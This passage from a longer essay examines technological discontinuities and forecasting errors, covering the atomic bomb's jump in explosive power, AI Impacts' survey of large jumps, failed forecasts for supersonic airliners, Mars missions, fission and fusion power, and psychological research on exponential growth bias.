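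Applying these rules takes a lot of judgment. The researchers decide whether the old trend was linear or exponential, and how far back it goes. They then calculate the rate from the first and last records in that period instead of fitting a curve to all of them. These choices matter little when the record is long and steady, but they matter a lot for explosives.

### The bomb as an explosive

Engineers compare explosives by their relative effectiveness, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the effect of one kilogram of the explosive. Grace puts the range before 1945 at about 0.5 to 2, and inventors took roughly a thousand years to get from the bottom of that range to the top. The Nagasaki bomb had a relative effectiveness of around 4,500. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of 15,000 tons of TNT, which gives a figure of about 3,400.

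Grace (2015) counts less than two doublings in the 1,100 years before the bomb and more than eleven when it arrived. If there were 1.8 doublings before the bomb, each took about 611 years. At that rate, the next 11.3 would take about 6,900 years, and subtracting the few years since the previous record doesn't change that rounded figure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a jump of around 7,000 years, while Grace (2015) estimated 6,000.

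The figure of 7,000 years depends heavily on the curve fitted to a handful of data points. According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), energy per kilogram rose by 20% in the century before 1945. That is a doubling time of 380 years, which shrinks the jump to about 4,300 years. A straight line makes the jump larger. If explosives gained 1.5 points in a thousand years, reaching 4,500 would take three million years. The bomb was far ahead of any trend one could draw through earlier explosives. The comparison also slightly understates the jump, since the weight of the atomic bomb includes its casing and machinery, while the other figures are for the explosive alone.

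AI Impacts thinks the jump was so large simply because splitting a nucleus releases vastly more energy than rearranging chemical bonds. People often attribute the suddenness instead to the chain reaction, which needs a critical mass and so can't start small. Timing probably contributed too. Grace notes that nobody realized a bomb was possible until it was already worth building one on a huge scale.

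There was no comparable jump in the cost of explosive power, though the evidence is thin and partly anecdotal. Before the Nagasaki flight, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, what his bomb cost, and Sweeney answered about $25 million. AI Impacts converts this to $335 million in 2014 money and divides it by 20,000 tons of TNT to get a cost per ton. This figure covers only the cost of making one more bomb once the factories exist. The average cost divides the cost of the whole project among the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests.

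| Explosive | Cost for the force of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, average to 1946 | $111,000 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs cost more than TNT for the same explosive power. But the figures for ordinary explosives cover only the chemicals, without a casing or fuse, and the comparison leaves out delivery, which was the expensive part of bombing. George Kistiakowsky's figures of 1941 put the cost of delivering TNT by bomber at $12,500 a ton. Sweeney's bomb cost $1,250 a ton in the money of the time, and it needed one bomber. Dividing the $2 billion cost of the project among the nine bombs raises the figure to about $11,000 a ton, close to Kistiakowsky's. So the atomic bomb cost about as much as conventional bombing at first and became much cheaper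 as the factories kept running.

### Ten large jumps in 37 trends

Grace's study covers 37 trends, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The sizes below are mostly from AI Impacts (2015), a page the group has since updated with the full results.

| Year | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 100 |
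| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second Atlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
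| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7, the first intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature without electrical resistance | 140 |

About a third of the trends contain at least one such jump, but this is weak evidence about technology in general because the researchers picked measures that seemed likely to show one. They started from about ninety examples of sudden advances that people had suggested at their request. AI Impacts offers the results only as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Even in this sample, each trend had only about one jump per thousand years. Several famous inventions, including penicillin, produced no clear jump on the measures the group tried, and the two AI trends in the set showed none either.

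Like the atomic bomb, high-temperature superconductors were a surprise that came from basic science. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987, a new class of materials raised the record to more than 90 degrees.

The first powered flight is not on the list, since the Flyer was slower than a train and barely left the ground. The aircraft speed record contains only one jump of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year jump by the British Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. Aviation makes the list because of the speed of Atlantic crossings. Grace calculates that the Flyer's speed of 30 miles per hour matched the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, so with enough fuel to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But no aircraft had the range until 1919. By then aircraft were four times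 as fast as ships, and sixteen years of gradual improvement entered the record at once.

Missiles brought a similar jump in 1957, when the R-7 cut the time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines cut out. To cross the Atlantic it has to reach roughly 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft to have made the crossing had averaged a few hundred. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, because they were rising faster than aircraft speeds and would eventually pass that 7,000-knot threshold.

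Forecasters can therefore foresee some jumps by finding the requirement that keeps a new technology from competing, such as range, and watching how quickly engineers are approaching it. This method would not have helped with the bomb before 1938, because nobody knew of the requirement. It would have helped a great deal from 1940, and the committees of 1941 in effect used it when they compared the critical mass with the output of a separation plant.

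A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. For example, speed records had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2's jump, and rose by 129 a year from then until 1965.

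### From demonstration to use

A jump on a chart need not change anything outside the laboratory. The demonstration-to-use lag varies enormously from one technology to the next.

| Technology | First working demonstration | First large use or result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Trinity test, July 1945 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 3 weeks |
| Laser | 1960 | Eye surgery, within 18 months | Up to 1.5 years |
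| Intercontinental missile | R-7 test, August 1957 | First missiles on alert, 1959 | About 2 years |
| Atlantic telegraph | First cable, 1858 | First lasting cable, 1866 | 8 years |
| Aeroplane | Kitty Hawk, December 1903 | First World War, August 1914 | 10.6 years |
| Spaceflight | Sputnik, October 1957 | Moon landing, July 1969 | 11.8 years |
| Penicillin | Alexander Fleming's discovery, 1928 | Large-scale treatment of soldiers, about 1944 | About 16 years |
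| Machine translation | Demonstration with a 250-word vocabulary, 1954 | Canadian weather forecasts, 1977 | 23 years |

Most of these dates are debatable. Doctors first injected a patient with purified penicillin in 1941, and counting from then reduces the lag to about three years. Much of the earlier delay was avoidable. Korzekwa blames it largely on scepticism and confusion about the drug, and mentions that Fleming himself insisted it was suitable only for surface infections. The telegraph's lag was eight years mostly because its promoter, Cyrus Field, had trouble raising money for another cable after the first failed within weeks.

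The Moon landing had slight practical consequences compared with satellites, which came sooner, but people cite it because its timetable was so short. When President Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade, the United States had sent one man into space, for 15 minutes. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years later. Kennedy's date, like the bomb committee's estimate of November 1941, was part of a plan backed by government money. The plan succeeded partly because smaller versions of the rockets already existed. The R-7 missile had put Sputnik into orbit less than two months after its first successful test.

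Money and urgency explain the short lags better than physics does. Governments wanted the bomb and the missile before either worked, whereas nobody had ordered an aeroplane by 1903.

### Poor first versions

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, noticed that the first version of a new technology is nearly always terrible. Of the patterns he saw in the cases he had examined, this one had the most examples. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. The Flyer, which a gust wrecked on the day it flew, would be another example.

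Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors racing for a first success sacrifice everything else to achieve it. For example, a crew trying to cross an ocean in a bomber fills it with fuel instead of bombs. Theodore Maiman built the first laser using a design that was less obviously useful than his rivals' but easier to get working.

Progress then tends to speed up. In the age of sail, the average speed of an Atlantic crossing took about 300 years to double. Steamships doubled it in about 50 years, and aircraft then doubled it twice in less than 40. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, and every six months for more than 15 years after Maiman's laser of 1960. A first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and people find its flaws once they can use it. Korzekwa considers this pattern weaker than the first one and gives computer hardware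 as a counterexample, since it kept improving at a remarkably smooth rate while engineers changed the underlying technology several times.

The atomic bomb fits the second pattern. By 1960 the United States had bombs with about 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the first ones, an average doubling time of a year and a half. But the atomic bomb does not fit the first pattern, because the first two used in war each destroyed a city.

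Korzekwa attributes this to the conditions of the Manhattan Project. The scientists needed a weapon that worked in the field, quickly and in secret, and they had very little uranium-235 or plutonium. So they solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that with more time and material, they would probably have first built at least one crude device too clumsy to use as a weapon.

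When Korzekwa posted the essay on a discussion forum, a reader objected that the first bomb could not have been weak, because nothing explodes below the critical mass, and designers later had to work hard to make small nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb was a crude and inefficient design with hardly any moving parts. Korzekwa replied that a crude device would have been larger and heavier, with much the same force. The designers had found that a gun-type plutonium bomb would be too long for an aircraft, which is part of the reason they developed implosion. He also compared the bomb with the laser, which had as great an advantage over older lights as the bomb had over TNT, and was about as simple. Maiman, who built the first laser, could afford to make one with no practical use, but the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb had cost something like a billion dollars, so nobody was going to spend it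 on an experiment.

Both points seem right. The physics of critical mass explains why the first bomb was so powerful, while scarcity and war explain why a bomber could carry it. There was also a feeble earlier milestone, Enrico Fermi's reactor of December 1942, which produced about half a watt. Whether the bomb breaks the pattern therefore depends partly on which milestone counts as the first version.

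### Choosing the measure

The same reader also argued that, for any invention, people can find one measure and period that make progress look smooth and others that make it look abrupt, so in his view a pattern that can be found in any possible history explains nothing. He thought forecasters would do better to study physics. Early measurements of atomic masses, unlike any chart of conventional explosives, would have shown how powerful a nuclear weapon could be.

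Parts of the AI Impacts study support his view. If ships had been growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of its time. But a steeper curve, which heads towards infinity in the late 1860s, fits the sizes of British warships better, and on that curve the Great Eastern was between 11 and 13 years ahead. The first Atlantic cable was over 2,000 years ahead for a message of 140 characters, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Grace also found that jumps were far more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, with an average of 4.6 jumps of any kind for each of the 16 features, compared with 0.7 for each of the other 22 measures.

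Physics would not have been enough on its own. Ernest Rutherford knew how much energy the nucleus held but saw no way to release it, and nobody could work out from the atomic masses when that would become possible. The choice of measure is also less arbitrary for someone with a particular decision to make. An air-defence planner in 1945 cared how much damage one aircraft could do. If one atomic bomb equalled the loads of 2,000 B-29s, as the American leaflets over Japan claimed, that damage had doubled eleven times at once. Switching to cost per ton would not have reassured the planner. The danger the reader describes is greatest when people choose the measure afterwards, to support a story about how the technology developed.

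Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not a law, and that nuclear weapons were an exception for identifiable reasons. He had estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of his patterns was mostly wrong. He also accepted another reader's criticism that his cases came mainly from a search for sudden jumps, and that there might be no clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world.

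He still thought the bomb belonged among the cases to compare with AGI, and that its development should make people more worried. In his essay, he writes that AI might break the first pattern, as the bomb did, if a multi-billion-dollar effort, by a state for example, produced a first version advanced enough to be a major global risk. In his account of the bomb, the price of a failed attempt matters most. Developers who can cheaply try poor versions will probably release some, which will warn everyone else. If each attempt costs billions, developers have a reason to make the first one work.

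## Forecasts that ran ahead of aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear energy also attracted forecasts that were far too optimistic, some of them from people who knew how wrong the pessimists had been. William Magruder ran the American government's programme to build a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. In July 1970 he told the National Press Club in Washington that the airlines supported the project "100 per cent" and thought 1978 a good date to start flying it (Magruder 1970, *The SST and the Good Earth*). The next day, in Los Angeles, he answered his critics by quoting Simon Newcomb on why an aeroplane could never land safely and Octave Chanute on why aircraft would never be commercial carriers. He said earlier forecasts of aircraft sales had usually been too low, so the official estimate of 500 American SSTs would probably be too low as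 well. Ten months later the Senate ended the programme, before anyone had finished a prototype.

Newcomb was the wrong precedent because he had denied that anyone could build a practical aeroplane from known materials, whereas Magruder himself said that nobody seriously doubted an SST could fly. Magruder's critics doubted that it would make money, and they worried about its noise and its effect on the atmosphere.

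### Supersonic airliners

Magruder's figure of 500 was modest for its time. FlightGlobal reports that forecasters told a 1967 airline conference to expect a market for 1,250 SSTs between 1972 and 1978. Boeing expected SSTs to take the passengers and leave the 747 to carry freight, so it made the 747's main deck wide enough for two shipping containers side by side. *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, by the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg, said that past technical progress should guide any estimate of the future and that SSTs would probably carry most long-haul traffic.

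Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* recounts how the American project soon ran into trouble. When President Kennedy launched it in 1963, he told Congress it would cost no more than a billion dollars. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings swung back in flight. Within a year its estimate of the aircraft's weight had risen from 500,000 pounds to 675,000. The extra weight meant a shorter range or fewer passengers, and a louder sonic boom, the pressure wave that a supersonic aircraft trails across the ground. Boeing gave up the swing wing in 1968 and started again. By May 1971 the government, contractors and airlines had spent a billion dollars, and the Senate voted 58 to 37 against spending more.

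The airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft but had put down only $58.5 million in deposits, or about $480,000 each, when the expected price was nearly $40 million. The orders were therefore weaker evidence of demand than they looked. The airlines were relieved when Congress voted to return the deposits.

Britain and France did build an SST. Concorde entered service in January 1976 and flew at twice the speed of sound, but only 14 ever carried paying passengers, all for British Airways and Air France. One crashed near Paris in July 2000, and the two airlines retired the rest in 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

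Airliners now fly slightly slower than in the 1960s. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives a cruising speed of 525 knots (604 miles per hour) for the Boeing 707 and between 480 and 510 knots for today's airliners. In *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, published around 1980, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, correctly predicted that subsonic aircraft would dominate long-range travel at least until the end of the century. The forecast came after two oil crises and Concorde's first years in service.

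The speed record for jets has stalled too. It rose from 822 miles per hour in August 1955 to 2,070 in 1965, an average of about 129 a year. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would now be close to 10,000. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, raised it to 2,193 in July 1976, and that record still stands fifty years later.

Companies are trying again to build civil supersonic aircraft. According to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), the XB-1, a small test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic, flew faster than sound in February 2025 without its boom reaching the ground. The method, called Mach cutoff, works only slightly above the speed of sound, at heights where the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) reports that NASA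 is testing an aircraft whose shape reduces the boom to a quiet thump.

On 30 June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed to replace its ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise limit. Operators would have to show that the sonic boom raises air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that this is the first of several rules that commercial flights would need, including one for noise at take-off and landing. The agency hopes to finish by mid-2027. Boom's planned airliner, the Overture, would carry 65 to 80 passengers at 1.7 times the speed of sound, according to MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85*. Concorde was faster and had more seats, and Boeing's 1970 design had room for more than 260 people.

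### The Moon and Mars

Expectations for space were even higher. In June 1969, a month before the first Moon landing, NASA's planners wanted a lunar base by 1976 and a crewed flight to Mars as early as the 1980s (NASA, *55 Years Ago*). Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, said of the journey to the planets, "It could be the early 1980s" (quoted in *Humans to Mars*). President Nixon had asked the Space Task Group, a committee under his vice president, what should follow Apollo. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years and could launch them by 1981.

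The public was enthusiastic as well. The airline Pan Am kept a waiting list for flights to the Moon, which it expected to begin in 2000. The list had 25,000 names by the day of the Moon landing, according to Smithsonian, and about 93,000 by 1971, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. Joining was free, so the list is better evidence of the mood of the time than of what people expected.

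The Space Task Group treated 1981 as a date that engineers could meet if the country paid for it, but asked Nixon to accept only the goal of reaching Mars before the end of the century. It also considered a programme limited only by technology, and rejected it as unaffordable. NASA's spending had already fallen from almost $6 billion a year to about $4 billion, and its workforce, including contractors, from 420,000 to 190,000. Nixon thought the plans far too expensive. The only major part he took up was the space shuttle, which he approved in 1972 and which first flew in 1981. Nobody has landed on the Moon since the last Apollo crew left in December 1972.

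A forecaster who expected spaceflight to keep advancing at the pace of Apollo was also assuming that Congress would keep paying for it. Congress had been cutting the funding since 1966, three years before the landing, and the figures were public.

### Power too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". People still disagree about what he meant, because he did not name the source of the electricity. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, argued that he meant fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The government's work on fusion power was still secret in 1954, so Strauss could not have mentioned it.

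The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, makes a good case that Strauss meant fission. Wellock found nothing about fusion in the papers for the speech, which dealt with fission throughout. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". In August 1955, when he could talk about fusion, he called it a very long-range prospect.

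Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power companies rejected his forecast. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth because fuel was a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel cuts the bill by a fifth, and the customer still has to pay for the power station and the wires. Strauss's other predictions in the speech were more accurate. Atlantic Council (2018) points out that people now live longer, travel faster and suffer fewer famines, much as he predicted.

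Fission now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but that electricity isn't cheap, mainly because reactors cost so much to build. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the originally estimated cost.

### Fusion in twenty years

The best-known forecast of fusion power came from Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme. On 8 August 1955 he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting that someone would find a way to control fusion "within the next two decades" (quoted by Gateway House). Time reported that some of the scientists there thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. According to a story in Modern Power Systems, reporters at the next conference asked him how long it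 would take now, and he replied "twenty minus two". If the story is true, he kept roughly to his original date, unlike the people who kept predicting a Soviet bomb in five years.

Strauss and Bhabha both argued from how quickly fission technology had developed. Strauss listed what scientists had achieved "all in 15 short years". Bhabha granted that fusion posed formidable problems, but reminded the delegates that less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi's first reactor.

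The comparison was misleading because fission has the natural advantage that nuclei do not repel the neutrons that split them. In fusion, two positively charged nuclei have to meet, and they repel each other, so a reactor has to heat its fuel to something like 100 million degrees and keep it together long enough for enough of the nuclei to fuse. People had achieved fusion with the hydrogen bomb in 1952, but they used a fission bomb to start it, which a power station cannot do.

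In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target holding a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. This was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. But the lasers drew some 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the fusion produced. No fusion plant supplies electricity to customers, half a century after the date Bhabha predicted.

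### Nuclear aircraft

The US Air Force also tried to combine the two technologies. In 1946 it began work on a bomber that was meant to fly for days on the heat of a reactor. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted B-36 bomber made 47 flights carrying a reactor, which ran during some of them but did not power the engines. The crew sat in a shielded compartment that weighed more than ten tons. Engineers did run jet engines on a reactor's heat in ground tests. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that after nearly 15 years and about a billion dollars, a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect.

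Nuclear-powered aircraft appealed to people because a pound of uranium holds vastly more energy than a pound of kerosene. But the weight of the shielding offset much of that advantage, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a town. By 1961 the Air Force could also refuel ordinary bombers in flight and had its first intercontinental missiles, so it had much less use for an aircraft that could stay in the air for very long periods.

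### Why progress stopped

| Forecast | Made | Result | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 SSTs between 1972 and 1978 | 1967 | 14 Concordes in airline service | Fuel use, price, too few passengers who would pay for speed |
| Moon base by 1976, Mars in the 1980s | 1969 | Neither | The end of Apollo's level of funding |
| Electricity too cheap to meter | 1954 | About a tenth of the world's electricity, at ordinary prices | Cost of building reactors |
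| Fusion power by 1975 | 1955 | None for customers by 2026 | Unsolved physics and engineering |
| Nuclear-powered bomber | 1946 onwards | Cancelled in 1961 | Weight of shielding, danger of crashes, better alternatives |

Only fusion failed mainly because nobody could make it work. Physical limits affected the others too, but mostly by making them more expensive. Airliners are the clearest example. The power needed for level flight rises with the cube of speed only while the drag area stays the same. Near the speed of sound the drag area grows, so power rises even faster. The NESS (2017) explains that air speeds up as it flows over parts of an aircraft, so some of it exceeds the speed of sound before the aircraft does, forming shock waves that sharply increase drag. Airliners cruise just below the speed at which this sharp increase begins. Above the speed of sound, the increase in drag area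 shrinks but doesn't disappear. A 747 gets roughly 17 pounds of lift for each pound of drag, while Concorde got about 7, so Concorde needed more than twice as much thrust per pound of weight.

Magruder's case for the SST left this out. He measured an aircraft's productivity as seats multiplied by speed. With two-thirds of the 747's passengers and three times its speed, the SST came out twice as productive. That is a fair measure if fuel is cheap. He told his Los Angeles audience that "faster means cheaper", and for as long as airlines had existed, each new generation of airliners had been both faster and cheaper per seat. Passengers did not have to choose between speed and a lower fare until Concorde, and then nearly all of them chose the lower fare.

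The forecasters were roughly right about the demand for air travel. The Aerospace Industries Association justified the SST with an estimate that air travel would grow by 200% by 1980 and by 400% by 1990. Air travel grew enormously, but the passengers flew on large subsonic jets like the 747.

Regulation explains less of the shortfall than people often suppose. The FAA banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, two years after the Senate ended the American SST project. Magruder's estimate of 500 sales also assumed that SSTs would fly supersonically only over the sea. The ban did restrict Concorde, and it has discouraged newer projects. People still dispute how much of nuclear power's cost comes from safety rules and how much from poor management and inexperience in building reactors. American reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, partly because electricity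 demand was growing more slowly than utilities had planned for.

The loss of government money most hurt projects with few private customers. Apollo had been a race with the Soviet Union, and the Space Task Group wrote that the United States had won it for the time being. The jet speed record has lasted so long for a similar reason. Satellites can photograph an enemy and missiles can reach one without a pilot, so no air force has needed a much faster jet enough to pay for it.

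### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Many technologies grow exponentially for a while and then level off. The standard description is the logistic curve,

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate, and t₀ the time at which x reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as the plain exponential

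y(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the first formula by the second gives

x/y = 1 − x/K

The fractional shortfall below the exponential therefore equals the share of the ceiling already reached. The last column below uses the doubling time from the early years.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Doubling times left until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
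| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose a technology has reached a level of 1. If its ceiling is 100, it is now 1% below the exponential, and if its ceiling is 1,000, it is 0.1% below. Historical records are rarely accurate enough to distinguish the two cases, although the ceiling is ten times higher in the second. Even a 10% shortfall is easy to miss, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential's growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides most of the gap. By the time the slowdown is obvious, the technology may be near half its ceiling, and an exponential forecast for even a few doubling times ahead will be far too high.

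Forecasters can just as easily announce a ceiling too early. When Fritz Wendel set his record in 1939, the speed of piston-engined aircraft was levelling off, but jets were flying faster within a few years. The ceiling applied to propellers and piston engines, and a curve fitted to their records could not have shown how fast aircraft with a different engine would fly. Not every technology follows a logistic curve, either. The jet speed record was accelerating shortly before it stalled, without the gradual slowdown of a logistic curve.

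### What a forecaster should check

Past speed alone doesn't show whether a trend will continue. A forecaster in 1970 who wanted to know about supersonic airliners could have found better evidence in these places:

- **Distance from a physical limit.** Engineers had understood the rise in drag near the speed of sound for decades. They could work out the fuel cost of crossing it before anyone built an airliner to try.
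- **The cost of the next improvement.** Boeing's weight estimates were getting worse each year, which is a bad sign in a project that has not yet flown.
- **Customers' own money.** A deposit of about 1% that an airline can get back is weak evidence. Full payment for the last improvement, without a subsidy, is much stronger.
- **The reason for the funding.** The government was paying most of the SST's development costs, largely to beat the Europeans, and a new Congress could decide that this no longer mattered.
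- **The steps that remain.** The committees of 1941 could list what a bomb still needed and who was working on it. Bhabha could not do this for fusion.
- **Rules and accidents.** A sonic boom affects millions of people who are not on the aircraft, so a forecast of sales has to include what they will put up with.

None of these would have been enough to predict a date, and a determined government can override several of them, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. But most of this evidence was public in 1970, and it pointed in the opposite direction from the speed records.

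## Why people misjudge fast technological change

Simon Newcomb thought no known material or engine could make a practical aeroplane, and William Magruder thought airlines would buy 500 supersonic planes. No single bias explains both errors. Psychologists have described several habits of judgment that could mislead a forecaster, some by making change seem slower than it is and others by making it seem faster. Most of the evidence comes from people, often students, who answered short questions in an experiment, a very different situation from Newcomb's or Magruder's.

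### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage each period. Stango and Zinman (2009) describe it in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* as a tendency to "linearize" such growth, or treat it as if it added the same amount each period.

Suppose a quantity doubled to y in the last period, an increase of y/2. A forecaster who expects the same increase every period will predict y × (1 + n/2) after n more periods. If the quantity keeps doubling, it will reach y × 2ⁿ.

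| Further doublings | Straight-line guess | Doubling series | Guess too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5y | 2y | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2y | 4y | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5y | 8y | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.5y | 32y | 9.1 |
| 10 | 6y | 1,024y | 171 |

The error in a straight-line forecast of exponential growth depends on how many times the quantity doubles, not on how many years pass. If a speed record doubles every nine years, a straight-line forecast nine years ahead is only 25% too low. The longest flight doubled about every 2.3 years between 1905 and 1919, or roughly four times in nine years, so the same method would have predicted less than a fifth of the true distance.

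The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on how people predict exponential growth in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for five years, 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict intuitively what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index reaches about 22,000 if it keeps growing at that rate. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

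Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the 1975 answers in a formula. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people extrapolate as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account and α is a number that varies from person to person, usually 1 or a little more. For most participants β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution series b is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a participant multiplies 148 by 1.22 five times and arrives at about 400. Simply repeating the last step, from 55 to 148, would have given 613. So people whose answers fit these values did worse than a straight line.

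Giving people longer series did not improve their forecasts of exponential growth, according to a 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend straight and exponential trends on scatterplots. Participants extended the straight trends precisely and with little bias, but often underestimated the exponential ones.

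The error also appears outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman used American household surveys that asked what it would cost to repay a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may answer 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes less after each monthly payment. Households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. In reviewing such work, Levy and Tasoff (2015) note in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that these households also had lower net worth. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the bias caused the debts.

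### Whether instruction helps

The coronavirus pandemic allowed psychologists to study how people perceive real exponential growth. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of cases in their country on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, respondents guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

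In a second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the spread speeds up. Their estimates curved upwards more than those of the other participants. In a third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Those who first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final figures 173% higher than those who answered at once. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the American work with German students in November 2020. They found a similarly strong bias, which a simple lesson again reduced.

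Lammers and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct. People showed it even when they were paid for accurate answers, and so did mathematically sophisticated people. The team suggests that a frightening epidemic made its own participants more ready to learn.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants guessed how many cases an imagined epidemic would reach after thirty days, starting from 974. Some were told that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days. These rates are almost the same, and both lead to about a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), estimates were also much more accurate when participants saw graphs on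 a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height.

Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth does little to prevent the mistake. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of participants in one group and 91% in another thought that other people would underestimate the number of cases, and then underestimated it themselves. People seem to need to work through the doublings one at a time.

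### When the straight line is closer

A sceptic in the 1880s who assumed that engines would stay heavy or improve slowly would have been wrong about flight.

A forecaster in 1901 who extrapolated from Octave Chanute's figures for steam engines would have misjudged the aircraft engines of 1940 with either a straight line or an exponential. Chanute's figures were 60 pounds per horsepower in about 1886 and 10 in 1901, or about 0.017 and 0.1 horsepower per pound. A straight line through them gives 0.32 horsepower per pound in 1940, about a third of the real figure of about 0.9. An exponential gives 10.6, or an engine weighing an ounce and a half per horsepower, which is nearly twelve times too high.

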